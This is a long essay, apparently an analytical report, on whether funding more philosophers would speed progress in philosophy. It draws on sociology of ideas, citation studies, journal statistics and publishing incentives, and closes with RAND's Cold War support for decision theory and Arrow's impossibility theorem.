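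For example, Greek philosophy had four main schools for several centuries after Aristotle: Plato's Academy, the Aristotelians, the Stoics and the Epicureans. Each owned property and had a steady income. They refined their arguments in reply to one another, but none gave up its basic position. Collins concludes that a school with secure funding can survive any amount of criticism. Endowing an institute for one theory therefore risks keeping that theory alive long after the arguments for it have failed.

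### New university posts in Germany

Money matters in this theory mainly because it changes how thinkers can earn a living. Collins claims that new philosophies appear when the institutions that support intellectuals change, for example when a new kind of school, patron or publishing market emerges.

Collins's main modern case is Germany around 1800, where reformers created the research university and professors began to claim posts on the basis of original work. The idealist philosophers led the reform and soon divided into rival camps around Kant, Fichte, Schelling, Schleiermacher and Hegel. He argues that a movement with a growing supply of jobs can split because it has more places in the attention space to fill. Those places become free as older schools lose their support. On this account, new posts do more to change which positions people discuss than to increase the number of positions.

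Arthur Schopenhauer arrived too late to attract much attention at first, although he had studied with Fichte and knew the circle around Goethe. When he lectured in Berlin in 1820, students went to Hegel instead. Readers took Schopenhauer's philosophy for another variation on Fichte's. He became famous only in the 1850s and 1860s, after opinion had turned against Hegel.

The timing counts against the simple claim that posts cause ideas. Kant published the *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1781, almost thirty years before the University of Berlin opened, and Collins himself notes that several idealists were already well known in the 1790s. Their success may have been as much a cause of the posts as a result of them.

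Collins also finds creativity among groups that are losing support. When the Buddhist monastic universities of medieval India declined, their philosophers combined rival views into new systems, and he counts one of them, Dharmakirti, among the greatest philosophers anywhere. If both gaining and losing money can set off a burst of ideas, the theory can explain almost any burst afterwards but does little to predict what a grant will do. The German posts were also a new kind of job, and adding more posts of an existing kind might not have the same effect.

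### Is the limit in philosophy or in its history books?

Collins ranks philosophers by the number of pages they receive in histories of philosophy. Fuller (2000), in *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy*, objects that twentieth-century professionals wrote these histories and that Collins accepts their view of their own subject too readily. Writers of such histories have limited space and like to sort a period into a few schools, so they might describe three to six schools in any period, however many were debated at the time.

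Distance adds to the problem. In *Further Reflections on the Most-Cited Works in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel describes the "winnowing of greats". The further people are from a group of thinkers, the larger the gap seems between the most eminent and the rest, partly because most of the rest have been forgotten.

The count also depends on how a school is defined. German idealism could be one position or, by Collins's own list, at least five, which would nearly fill the attention space without counting the idealists' opponents. The law also covers only schools that last, so a period with ten active schools doesn't contradict it if several of them leave no successors. A stricter test would count the positions that appear in letters, lecture lists and reviews from the time, whether or not they survived.

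Forgotten people may also have mattered more than the histories suggest. Gilbert (2016), in *Elias and the Sociology of Ideas*, discusses Søren Kierkegaard, whom Collins connects to the idealists through Schelling's lectures. Kierkegaard found those lectures disappointing, and there is no evidence that he tried to talk with Schelling. Much of his first major work began as notes and articles in Copenhagen, but Collins's theory can't explain his creativity by his Danish circle because it counts only canonical philosophers as important contacts. Gilbert also calls emotional energy a "black box" because the theory does not explain where the emotions come from.

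Schopenhauer is the clearest example of the difference between fame and quality. He had published his main work before 1820, and his basic ideas changed little in the decades when few people read him. Collins likewise says that overlooked thinkers often have ideas good enough for the field to have built on instead. His critics are right that he measures reputation, but that doesn't refute the claim that reputation is scarce. If a funder pays for more philosophers, they could have good ideas that their contemporaries never take up.

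This way of measuring works worst for ethics. According to Fuller, Collins finds progress in ethics only with the rise of metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Fuller thinks that much of the interesting development was happening in the professional ethics of medicine, law, business and engineering. A history of great philosophers leaves out most of this professional ethics, although it is the kind people are most likely to use.

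The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu also described thinkers as rivals for position in a field, but he gave more weight to what they bring from outside, such as family background and schooling, and to the ways academic quarrels reflect divisions in society. Collins gives these forces only an indirect role. Bourdieu's theory sets no fixed number of positions, so it gives more reason to hope that expanding a field would help, though it also suggests that people with the right background will get most of the new places.

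The most serious gap here is that Collins's law comes from communities far smaller than the one a funder would be expanding. He identifies about 2,700 philosophers between 600 BC and AD 1900, and American departments alone now employ more than three times as many.

### Citations in large fields

Citation data can show what happens to attention in fields as large as today's. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014. The Web of Science database sorts these papers into 241 subjects. Chu and Evans measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it in a year.

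The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 if every paper gets the same share of citations and 1 if a single paper gets them all. It was about 0.5 in the largest fields. When electrical engineering grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers increased their share of citations from 8.6% to 16.7%, while the bottom half's share fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

The study measured turnover by comparing the ranking of each field's 50 most cited papers in one year with their ranking a year later. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same. The predicted correlation was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top papers kept getting as many citations each year, while yearly citations to papers just outside the top 1% fell by about 17% a year.

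Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too much to read judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors link their work to those. New ideas also interfere with one another, like sand falling on a pile. When the sand falls slowly, a single grain can eventually start an avalanche across the whole pile, but when it falls quickly, many small avalanches interrupt one another. A successful paper took a median of nine years to reach the top 0.1% in small fields but less than a year in the largest, which left no time for its reputation to spread gradually from reader to reader.

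They also used a measure of disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the works it built on. Multiplying their percentages by the size of the field gives the number of highly disruptive papers:

| Papers a year | Disruptive | Highly disruptive | Number highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

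The number of highly disruptive papers still rises, but more and more slowly. The elasticity is about 0.6 between the first two rows and 0.2 between the last two. If the roughly 9,500 philosophers in permanent posts who work or publish in English each wrote one paper a year, philosophy would be close to the middle row. If philosophers behave like scientists, doubling its output would produce between 17% and 53% more highly disruptive papers.

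It is unclear whether the data include any philosophers. Chu and Evans name only fields in science, medicine, engineering and mathematics, and their released data identify fields only by number.

### Size or age?

Fields usually grow as they age, so a large field may have a stable canon because its members found good foundations long ago, rather than because of its size. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans try to separate the effects of size and age by adjusting for the calendar year and for lasting differences between subjects. With these adjustments, a tenfold increase in papers raises the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Without them, the rise is about 0.25, so size may explain little more than a third of the pattern. Chu and Evans accept that they can't rule out age directly. But they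 also followed individual electrical engineers, who became about two percentage points more likely to cite a top-0.1% paper when their field was ten times larger, so the change doesn't come only from new people with different habits.

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole analysis, but later studies bear on parts of it. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) covers 41 million articles and finds that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same for six decades while total output grew rapidly. That would mean an elasticity near zero, lower than either figure from Chu and Evans. Critics have suspected that missing data exaggerate the decline in disruption, because a paper automatically looks disruptive if the database lacks its reference list. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) examines such papers and defends the finding of a decline.

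AI research has recently grown very fast. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) finds that inequality of attention and citations was flat until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and then rose. The share of new ideas, which the study measures by counting new nouns, jumped after the breakthrough and later fell. The field was already growing quickly before 2017, so a breakthrough may concentrate attention more than growth does.

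Concentration is not always a fault, either. *A simulation-based analysis of the impact of rhetorical citations in science* starts from the intuition that if researchers cited papers purely on merit, a few excellent papers would receive an even larger share of citations. A stable canon is also compatible with progress. According to Chu and Evans, the same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet the field has clearly not stagnated.

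### What philosophers pay attention to

Philosophers cite sparingly. The sociologist Kieran Healy analysed four leading general journals from 1993 to 2013 in *A Co-Citation Network for Philosophy* (2013), linking two works whenever the same article cited both. About 2,200 articles contained 34,000 citations, or roughly 15 each. Ten citations in two decades were enough to put a work among the top 500. His follow-up, *Citation Networks in Philosophy* (2013), reports that David Lewis and Saul Kripke dominated the centre of the network and that only 49 of the top 500 works had appeared since 2000. The small number of recent works partly reflects the method, since they had less time to collect citations.

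*A short and informal replication of Petrovich and Buonomo 2018* (Noichl 2019) analyzes citations in five general philosophy journals from 1985 to 2014. Citation inequality peaked in the early 2000s and then fell slightly, so attention in philosophy has not become steadily more concentrated. In every period, more than 93% of the cited works belonged to one connected network, and any two works in it were about three links apart on average. But the journals published about the same number of papers each year, so the study can't show how growth in the field would change these patterns. The journals also leave out much specialist work.

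The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* covers more of the subject and gives a different impression. By Schwitzgebel's latest count, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* is the most cited work published since 1900, but it appears in only 127 of 1,778 main entries (7%). The tenth most cited work appears in 57 entries and the hundredth in 23. Philosophers evidently share a few classics, but most topics have their own literature.

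In *Further Reflections on the Most-Cited Works in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Schwitzgebel also calculates how much of each author's influence depends on a single work. Of the entries that cite Rawls, 76% cite *A Theory of Justice*. The figure is 82% for Thomas Kuhn and *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, but only 23% for Lewis, the most cited philosopher. Schwitzgebel expects later generations to forget all but the most influential works, which would favour authors like Kuhn over those like Lewis. If so, future historians may see even fewer positions in the late twentieth century than people did at the time.

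### Would extra philosophers find readers?

Total attention in philosophy isn't fixed, because every new philosopher also reads. If articles still cite about 15 works each, twice as many articles will contain twice as many citations, and the average paper need not lose any. Michael Huemer argues that new papers only take readers from better ones. His argument works for papers that add no readers, such as extra papers by people already in the profession, but it is weaker for papers by philosophers in newly created jobs.

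Doubling the number of philosophers may not double the number of works that they have all read. Twice as many people working on free will would probably still argue about a handful of theories, but they could improve those theories, since the best of 200 attempts is usually a little better than the best of 100. However, the field would have to recognize the best versions no matter who proposed them, and having a famous supervisor seems to help philosophers get their work recognized.

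New subfields offer a way around the limit. Collins treats each subfield as a separate attention space with a few rival positions. Twenty people who start a new subfield could therefore develop three or four positions that others in it take seriously, while the same twenty might add none to the debate on free will. Chu and Evans concede that progress may now be happening in subfields too small to show up in their data.

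Philosophers working in other languages can already develop positions without competing for the attention of English-language readers. *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy* (2017) finds that, in a sample of articles from elite English-language journals, 97% of citations are to works first written in English, so philosophers who publish in Chinese or Spanish hardly compete for attention there. Separate communities can also make different discoveries, as Soviet and American mathematicians did. But someone eventually has to combine the results, and 96% of those journals' editorial board members work in mainly English-speaking countries. A funder who pays for philosophy in other languages should probably pay for translation too.

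Collins thinks intellectual life was most innovative when several networks met in one or a few centres, as in the Athens of Socrates. He worries that modern intellectuals have too many schools and no common place to argue, so dividing philosophy further could make matters worse. Philosophers in different subfields may solve the same problem in different vocabularies without noticing. Large questions, such as how much present people should sacrifice for future ones, also require somebody who understands ethics, economics and probability theory. Specialists tend to treat outsiders who work across fields in this way as intruders.

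How much the limit matters depends on who has to accept the result. A better rule for allocating donated organs needs attention only from a few dozen specialists and the hospitals that would use it. The breakthrough that Wei Dai hopes for, a way of deliberating about values that everyone would eventually accept, would have to become one of the few positions that the whole field attends to. Hiring more people may produce better candidates for that attention, but it probably won't let the field attend to many more positions at once.

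## Do publishing incentives waste the extra effort?

Most philosophers have to publish to get and keep a job, so they choose their topics partly by what editors will accept and what hiring committees will give credit for. If editors and committees favour papers that few people need, some of the research time a funder pays for will go into writing them.

### How a paper gets published

A philosopher sends a paper to one journal at a time. An editor either rejects it straight away (a desk rejection) or asks other philosophers who know the subject, called referees, to report on it. The referees usually don't know who wrote the paper. They may recommend accepting it, rejecting it or inviting the author to send an improved version ("revise and resubmit"). Leading journals hardly ever accept the first version of a paper. After a rejection, the author can try another journal, where the process starts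 again.

The Philosophy Journal Insight Project collected statistics from 60 journals for 2023. According to PJIP (2024), 50 of them accepted an average of 21.1% of submissions. The most prestigious journals accept far fewer:

| Journal | Period | Submissions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics* | 2022 | 510 | 2% |
| *Philosophical Review* | 2023 | – | 2.2% |
| *Journal of Philosophy* | March–May 2024 | 238 | 1.6% |
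| *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* | 2024 | 607 | 10% |
| *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy* | 2025 | 88 | 16.3% |

The figure for the *Philosophical Review* comes from PJIP, and the figure for *Ethics* comes from a reader's comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025). The editors of the other three journals publish their own figures.

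The *Journal of Philosophy* publishes only about thirty papers a year, and it received 403 in the first half of 2025. If submissions continued at that rate, it would have room for fewer than 4% of them. *Daily Nous* drew attention to the journal because it had accepted only one of the 403, but later acknowledged that this looks worse than it is. The editors were still reviewing 108 papers and had asked nine authors for revisions, and the count left out papers submitted earlier.

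PJIP found that a desk rejection took 14 days on average and a full review took 95. Authors report longer waits in the APA Journal Survey, where the *Journal of Philosophy* took an average of 7.7 months to respond. These authors also report a 22% acceptance rate, so they are not a typical sample.

These delays add up. Suppose a good paper has a 10% chance of acceptance at each leading journal, and half of the journals reject it without review. Based on PJIP's average times, trying six journals would take about eleven months and give the paper a 47% chance of being accepted.

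### More submissions than places

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) received 403 submissions in 2011 and 607 in 2024, after a peak of 706 in 2020. That is an increase of about 50%, while the number of tenure-line philosophers in the United States rose by about 6% between 2012 and 2023. So most of the extra submissions probably come from people writing more papers, sending each paper to more journals, or working outside the United States. AI-written papers may now be adding to the total.

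Some journals limit submissions. A reader of Leiter Reports' *Limits on article submissions during a specified time period?* (2026) pointed out that *Mind* allows each author one submission a year, and others replied that the *Philosophical Review* has the same rule. Some journals stop accepting new papers for part of the year.

Whether extra philosophers would publish more therefore depends on how journals respond to more submissions. BJPS has kept its acceptance rate fairly stable as submissions have grown, so it publishes more papers, though they wait a long time to appear in print. But at the *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy* (EuJAP), submissions rose from 42 to 88 between 2021 and 2025 while accepted papers fell from about 26 to 14, according to the journal's *Acceptance rates and review time*.

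New journals also keep opening, so most of the extra papers would probably appear somewhere. But the most prestigious journals would add few places, and newcomers would compete for them with people already in the profession, as the Soviet mathematicians did.

Money could create some of these places. Antony Eagle, who edits the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, commented on the *Daily Nous* article that printing costs very little. The large costs are copy-editing, typesetting and staff, and Eagle's university gives him no time off for editing. But Kenny Easwaran argued in another comment that editors also have to ration readers' attention. If readers can read 100 papers a year from a journal, they can't read more just because more people submit.

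### What a career requires

A common rule of thumb for American research universities is that a philosopher needs one to three good articles for a first tenure-track job, then about one a year until the tenure decision in the sixth year. No survey gives the actual number. Some departments expect a book, and colleges that mainly teach ask for less.

Answering a question on a public website, the philosopher Alexander George thought the most obvious reason for the growth in philosophical publishing was that universities had tied promotion to it (George 2005). If so, the number of papers is a poor measure of how many philosophers have something new to report.

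### Why small questions are safer

A young philosopher with six years to earn tenure has good reason to avoid a book that might take ten. Peer review also discourages ambitious papers. Suppose that a referee is 90% likely to accept each step of an argument, and that the editor publishes only papers that satisfy two referees. A paper with three steps then has a 53% chance of being published, and one with ten steps has a 12% chance. The example assumes that every judgement is independent, which exaggerates the difference, but requiring two satisfied referees is realistic. One author told the APA Journal Survey in 2026 that the editor of "AJP" had described this rule.

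Work that crosses fields has a further disadvantage. A paper on what people today owe future generations might need one referee who knows ethics and another who knows economics, and either may find the part in their own field too elementary.

Daniel Dennett gave the best-known description of where this can lead in *Higher-Order Truths about Chmess* (2006). Chmess, a game he invented, is chess except that the king can move two squares in any direction instead of one. There are as many truths to discover about chmess as about chess, and proving them would take just as much skill, but hardly anyone plays it. Someone could still publish a proof about it, someone else could find a mistake, and others could defend the original. Dennett feared that many graduate students were spending their careers on philosophical debates of this kind. He suggested that they try explaining their problem to people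 outside philosophy, or to undergraduates, and see whether they could get anyone to care.

In *Philosophy Inside Out* (2011), Philip Kitcher argues that philosophers have treated abstract work on knowledge, language and metaphysics as the core of their subject, and questions from life and the sciences as its edge. He compares them to imagined musicians who come to admire only the most difficult technical exercises and look down on colleagues who still play for an audience. He would put questions from life and the sciences at the centre and judge technical work by how much it helps with them.

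In his post *The End of Analytic Philosophy*, Liam Kofi Bright says that philosophers, especially younger ones, lack confidence in analytic philosophy, the tradition of explicit argument and clear definitions that dominates English-speaking departments. He says they doubt that it can solve its own problems, that anyone can reform it to do better, and that the problems are worth solving. Brewer, who studied philosophy and decided against a career in it, quotes the post and thinks the need to publish makes this worse, because the profession rewards puzzle-solving over large questions that are hard to state precisely.

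Incentives may not be the main cause, though. The *Journal of Philosophy* does not publish papers that mainly comment on articles from other journals, so writing a small reply is a poor way to get into one of the most prestigious journals. Tom Hurka's explanation, that debates become narrower as people work out the details of an earlier great book, would apply even if nobody counted publications. Philosophers also got stuck before anyone counted publications. In Hear This Idea's *Nikhil Krishnan on the History and Future of Analytic Philosophy*, Krishnan describes Oxford philosophers of about a century ago repeating the same moves in a debate between realism and idealism, although they were free to write about anything.

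### Divided labour without trust

Answers to small questions, even well-chosen ones, help with large questions only if somebody can put them together. In *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (*Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, 2026), Lewis Ross argues that philosophers have made this unusually difficult. The paper starts from a mismatch between how philosophers organize their work and how they treat one another's conclusions.

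Philosophers divide their labour as scientists do. Someone who thinks that whether an action is right depends on its consequences has to ask which consequences matter, then what makes a life go well, and then how to measure that. Each question breaks into smaller ones with their own specialists. Scientists can take other specialists' findings as given and build on them, but philosophers generally think it is wrong to accept a philosophical claim because an expert has asserted it. Colleagues of a specialist on well-being therefore have to check the specialist's argument themselves.

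If so, a philosopher may spend years on papers that few people read and hardly anyone relies on. Specialization then leaves the profession as a whole worse off, because it helps only when philosophers trust each other's work, and they refuse to.

Ross accepts that philosophers can see for themselves that an argument works, without having to trust its author. Nobody accepts Gettier's cases on his authority, for example. But Ross points out that checking an argument takes effort, so philosophers can't do it for thousands of papers. A philosopher who carefully checked one new paper a week would cover about 50 a year. If the roughly 9,500 English-language philosophers in permanent posts each wrote one paper a year, those 50 would be about 0.5% of the total.

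Some philosophers explain the distrust by saying that philosophical questions have no true answers, or that philosophy aims at something other than truth. Ross prefers the simpler explanation that experts disagree. Someone who asks one expert about the nature of right action could have got a different answer from another, so deferring to either would be arbitrary.

This explanation also indicates where trust would be reasonable, and Ross bases a partial answer on this. Experts disagree much less within a research programme, a group of people who share methods and basic assumptions. One theorist of voting and collective choice can use another's theorem without repeating the proof. Someone who judges policies by their effect on everyone's welfare can rely on a like-minded colleague's analysis of a health programme. Philosophers build on their own earlier conclusions without going back to first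 principles each time, and Ross sees no reason why a group with the same starting points shouldn't do so together.

Ross therefore looks for progress in these small communities. The whole profession can't count as knowing what its members have published, because they don't accept it as a group and much of it is contradictory. A community that works from true assumptions by a reliable method could know the answer to a big question, even if its rivals deny it. He compares its members to a child who went to a school that taught evolution instead of creationism. The child was lucky but still knows some science. On this view, philosophers may already have answered many big questions without the profession agreeing on the answers.

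Rival programmes contradict one another, so most of them must be wrong, and any given philosopher probably belongs to a mistaken one. Ross says their work may still help someone else find the truth. If a question has the three to six rival positions that Randall Collins's law allows, and a funder spreads new posts evenly among them, at most a sixth to a third of the new people will be developing the right one. The others can still improve it with their objections. If the funder backs a single programme instead, its researchers will find it easier to build on one another's results, but the theory they share may be false.

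Beebee (2025), in *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine*, is less worried about trust, because she doesn't think society pays for philosophers' beliefs. She compares the profession to a machine that takes in proposals, subjects them to criticism and puts out theories that are reasonably complete, plausible and consistent with the evidence. These theories are in books and articles for anyone to use, whether or not their authors believe them. On this account, a paper that exposes a weakness in a theory is useful even if philosophers never reach agreement. But the people developing the theory need to learn about the weakness, which they can't do from a paper nobody reads.

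### The case for narrow work

Philosophers often find errors by working on small questions. Gettier's paper was three pages long and dealt with one definition. According to a well-known story, he wrote it because colleagues warned him that he had published too little to get tenure. If the story is true, the pressure to publish led to one of the most influential papers of the century.

Narrow work also contributes to cumulative progress in formal fields such as logic, where people agree on what counts as a proof. Results in these fields show what follows from assumptions about, say, fairness, but don't establish that the assumptions are right.

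The remaining defence is that nobody can tell in advance which puzzle will matter. Brewer thinks most professional philosophy is close to pointless, but concedes that good bets often look bad afterwards when people are looking for rare, large successes. This is a much stronger reason to fund many different puzzles than to fund another reply in a long debate that has interested only its participants. Dennett's test could help a funder tell these cases apart, although it would be unfair to technical work that outsiders can't appreciate until someone finds a use for it.

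### Should journals stop reviewing papers before publication?

*Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (Heesen and Bright, 2021) proposes letting authors publish their own papers in online archives whenever they think them ready. Editors would then choose the best published papers for collections, with help from referees. Parts of mathematics and physics already work much like this. Authors would share results sooner, and researchers could spend less time reviewing.

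They compare many possible effects of the change. Where there is enough evidence to judge, they find that it would be beneficial or neutral. They find too little evidence on some effects, including whether unknown authors would still find readers and whether outsiders would lose a useful guarantee of quality. They also know of no detailed study comparing fields before and after such a change.

*Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, a reply to Bright and Heesen, objects that they ignore the burden of switching and how review before publication may prevent bias. If referees don't know who wrote a paper, a graduate student has some chance against a famous professor. In an open archive, readers would see the names. Bright and Heesen themselves write elsewhere that people who already have an audience find it easier to get a larger one.

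The saving in referees' time would probably be modest. PJIP's figures imply about 0.9 completed reports per submission. At that rate, the 6,681 papers that 24 journals received would have produced some 5,900 reports. If a report takes one working day, that is about 27 philosopher-years. Even if the total for all philosophy journals were six times as high, it would be only about 160 philosopher-years, or 5% of the research time of those 9,500 philosophers. The saving would be smaller than that because Heesen and Bright's plan keeps some of the reviewing.

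Earlier publication might matter more. If every paper came out a year sooner, philosophers would get a one-time gain of a year, but the number of new ideas per year would stay the same. The gain is larger in a debate where each paper can't be written until the last one is published. Cutting six months from each of ten successive replies would save five years. The real saving would be smaller, though, because many philosophers already share drafts.

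Ending review would also do little about narrow topics if hiring committees counted the papers that editors chose for their collections, because young philosophers would still want to write whatever those editors liked.

### Teams, syntheses and prizes

In 2024, co-authored papers were 24% of submissions to BJPS and 32% of accepted papers, so they were about one and a half times as likely to be accepted as single-author papers. They have done at least as well in every year since 2011. But the number of accepted papers is small, and people who find co-authors may be better connected or work on topics that editors prefer.

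Large teams could also address Ross's problem directly by giving other philosophers results they can rely on. In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and 28 other philosophers and economists published a joint statement on the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The signatories held different theories but agreed that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies this conclusion. In the same year, Florian Cova and colleagues reported that they had repeated 40 studies from experimental philosophy, which uses surveys to test people's judgements, and had got the original result about 70% of the time. Both projects produced results that specialists in other areas could use without redoing the work, though neither shows that teams are better at having new ideas.

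Syntheses bring together the work of many specialists. *Synthetic Philosophy* argues that extreme specialization gives philosophers an opportunity to write them, though it rejects parts of Kitcher's approach. There is little evidence on how much syntheses speed up progress, but authors clearly lack a reason to write them, since the *Journal of Philosophy* won't publish papers that are mainly expository. A funder who wants syntheses may have to commission them.

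Prizes for set problems have a long history in philosophy. Rousseau became famous by winning the Academy of Dijon's essay competition in 1750, and Schopenhauer won a Norwegian prize in 1839 for an essay on free will. Schopenhauer was also the only entrant in a Danish competition on the foundation of morality, but the judges refused him the prize in 1840. Mathematicians can check whether someone has proved a conjecture, but the judges of a philosophy prize have to decide whether an argument convinces them. Prizes are therefore more promising for drawing attention to a neglected question than for paying for its solution.

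### Is money worth less than reform?

Suppose 40% of philosophical research effort goes into papers that add nothing, and the other 60% is useful. Doubling the number of researchers without changing their incentives would double the useful effort. A reform that halved the waste would raise the useful share from 60% to 80%, an increase of a third. If the elasticity of new ideas to useful effort is 0.5, doubling the researchers would produce 41% more ideas and the reform would produce 15% more.

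Reform could add as much useful effort as doubling research time only if at least half of current effort is wasted, because even a perfect reform only puts the wasted part to use. But doubling American research time would cost about $300 million a year. Expanding it by 10%, for about $30 million a year, would add 10% to useful effort, and so would a reform that raised the useful share from 60% to 66%. If a funder could bring about such a reform for a few million dollars, it would be much better value. However, nobody has measured the wasted share or shown that any of the proposed reforms reduces it.

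More money may also increase the share of effort that is wasted. If the number of philosophers doubled but the leading journals published no more papers, authors might spend more time on resubmission and choose even safer topics. If the useful share of their effort fell from 60% to 50%, doubling the number of philosophers would increase useful effort by only 67%.

A funder can avoid this without reforming the whole profession by setting different terms for the posts it pays for. An institute could let its members spend five years on one hard problem and judge them on a single piece of work. Short postdoctoral posts are cheap but poorly suited to this, because someone whose contract ends in two years will need another job, and the hiring committee will probably count papers.

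## Did Cold War money create decision theory, game theory and social choice?

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, let its staff work on hard problems without having to teach or earn tenure. From the late 1940s, it used US Air Force money to pay mathematicians, economists and a few philosophers for abstract work in three young subjects. Decision theory studies how a person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision. Philosophers now use all three, so if RAND's money created them, a large grant can sometimes open up new areas of philosophy.

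### How the Air Force came to employ philosophers

General Henry Arnold, who commanded the American army's air forces in the Second World War, wanted scientists to keep planning for the military after it ended. Project RAND began as a $10 million contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. It had more than 200 professional staff in less than two years, according to Hounshell (1997), *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*. In 1948 it left Douglas and became an independent non-profit in Santa Monica, California. The Ford Foundation gave it a large interest-free loan and backed its borrowing from commercial lenders.

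Most of the work was engineering. In the first half of 1949, the departments for missiles, electronics, aircraft and nuclear physics received 71% of the research budget. Mathematics received 12%, social science 11% and economics 6%. If staff numbers were proportional to budgets, about sixty people worked in mathematics, social science and economics combined.

The Air Force paid for theory because RAND's founders hoped to build a complete science of warfare, which required a way to measure how much a weapon or a target contributes to winning. In December 1946 RAND's staff and consultants met to decide how to do this. The statistician Samuel Wilks wanted to stay close to hard data, such as the number of weapons available and the damage they do. Olaf Helmer, a German philosopher and logician on the staff, wanted general methods for making decisions under uncertainty. According to Hounshell,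 the group chose something closer to Helmer's plan, and much of RAND's best-known work followed from that choice.

Other philosophers worked there besides Helmer. Abraham Kaplan worked on prediction in social affairs. J. C. C. McKinsey, a logician, taught game theory to his colleagues and wrote an early textbook on it. Nicholas Rescher joined in the 1950s. He and Helmer wrote *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, a paper about how to use expert judgement in fields without exact laws. Helmer's group also developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

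Other funders supported the same subjects. The Office of Naval Research, which the US Navy set up in 1946, paid for work on games and optimization at Princeton under the mathematician Albert Tucker. It also supported the project at Columbia University that led to *Games and Decisions* (1957), the textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa from which many philosophers learned the subject. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that the Ford Foundation and the University of Michigan sponsored a conference on decision experiments in 1952 and held it in Santa Monica so that RAND's game theorists could come.

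### A question about the Soviet Union

Kenneth Arrow came to RAND in the summer of 1948 as a 26-year-old economist without a doctorate. He had spent a discouraging year at the Cowles Commission, a centre for mathematical economics in Chicago, and had already given up on one dissertation. In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987), he recalls that the halls were full of people working on game theory.

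Helmer told Arrow he was bothered that his colleagues were treating the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. Game theory assigns each player a utility function, a set of numbers that represent how much the player wants each outcome. A person might have one, but Helmer didn't see what it could mean for a country to have one. Arrow replied that economists had already dealt with this. Abram Bergson had described a "social welfare function", which ranks the possible states of a society on the basis of its members' welfare. Helmer asked Arrow to explain in writing how it settled the question.

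Arrow began with people's rankings of the options and looked for a rule that would turn them into one ranking for the whole society. He already knew that majority voting would not do. Suppose three voters rank three options like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so they don't give a ranking. The French mathematician Condorcet had described such cycles in 1785.

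Arrow tried other rules, and when each of them failed he began to suspect that they all would. In the form that textbooks now use, his theorem concerns four conditions:

1. The rule works for any rankings that people may have, and always yields a consistent ranking. If society puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
2. If everybody prefers A to B, society puts A above B.
3. Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on where they put C. (Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
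4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences society follows whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are at least three options. A points system, for example, fails the third. Suppose a first place earns two points and a second place one. Three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, so B beats A by seven points to six. If the last two voters move C to the bottom, A beats B by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

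The general proof uses the voting cycle again. A group is decisive for one option over another if society prefers the first whenever everyone in the group does and everyone else disagrees. The second condition makes the group of all voters decisive for every pair.

1. Take the smallest group that is decisive for any pair, and call the pair A over B. Suppose the group has several members, one of whom is Ann.
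2. Let Ann rank A, B, C. Let the rest of her group rank C, A, B, and let everyone outside it rank B, C, A. The group agrees on A over B, so society puts A above B.
3. Society can't put C above B, because only the rest of Ann's group want that, and they would then be a smaller decisive group. So B is at least level with C, and A is above C.
4. Ann is the only person who prefers A to C. She is therefore decisive on her own, and the smallest group has one member.
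5. Her power now spreads. Let Ann rank A, C, B, and let everyone else put C above both A and B. Society puts A above C because Ann decides that pair, and C above B because everyone agrees. It must then put A above B, whatever the others think about A and B. Similar steps extend her power to every other pair, which makes her a dictator.

Arrow had a first version within about a week and showed it to Kaplan, whom he remembered as the only person there who could appreciate both the philosophy and some of the technical side. A couple of weeks later, while sleeping badly one night, he saw the whole proof. It became a RAND memorandum in July 1949 and a book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, in 1951. The mathematician Julian Blau later found a mistake in the original version, which Arrow corrected.

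So the answer to Helmer was that citizens' rankings don't always add up to a ranking for their country. Every way of voting has to give up at least one of the conditions, though that doesn't make them all hopeless. People still disagree about which condition to give up. AIER, an American economic research institute, explains that the third condition prevents anyone from attaching numbers to the strength of people's preferences and adding them up. John Harsanyi, a student of Arrow's, showed how such a sum could produce a social ranking, although people would have to agree on how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that imposing the condition on every ethical method was a mistake, and that reading the theorem as a disturbing paradox led many economists to abandon the theory of social welfare as a dead end.

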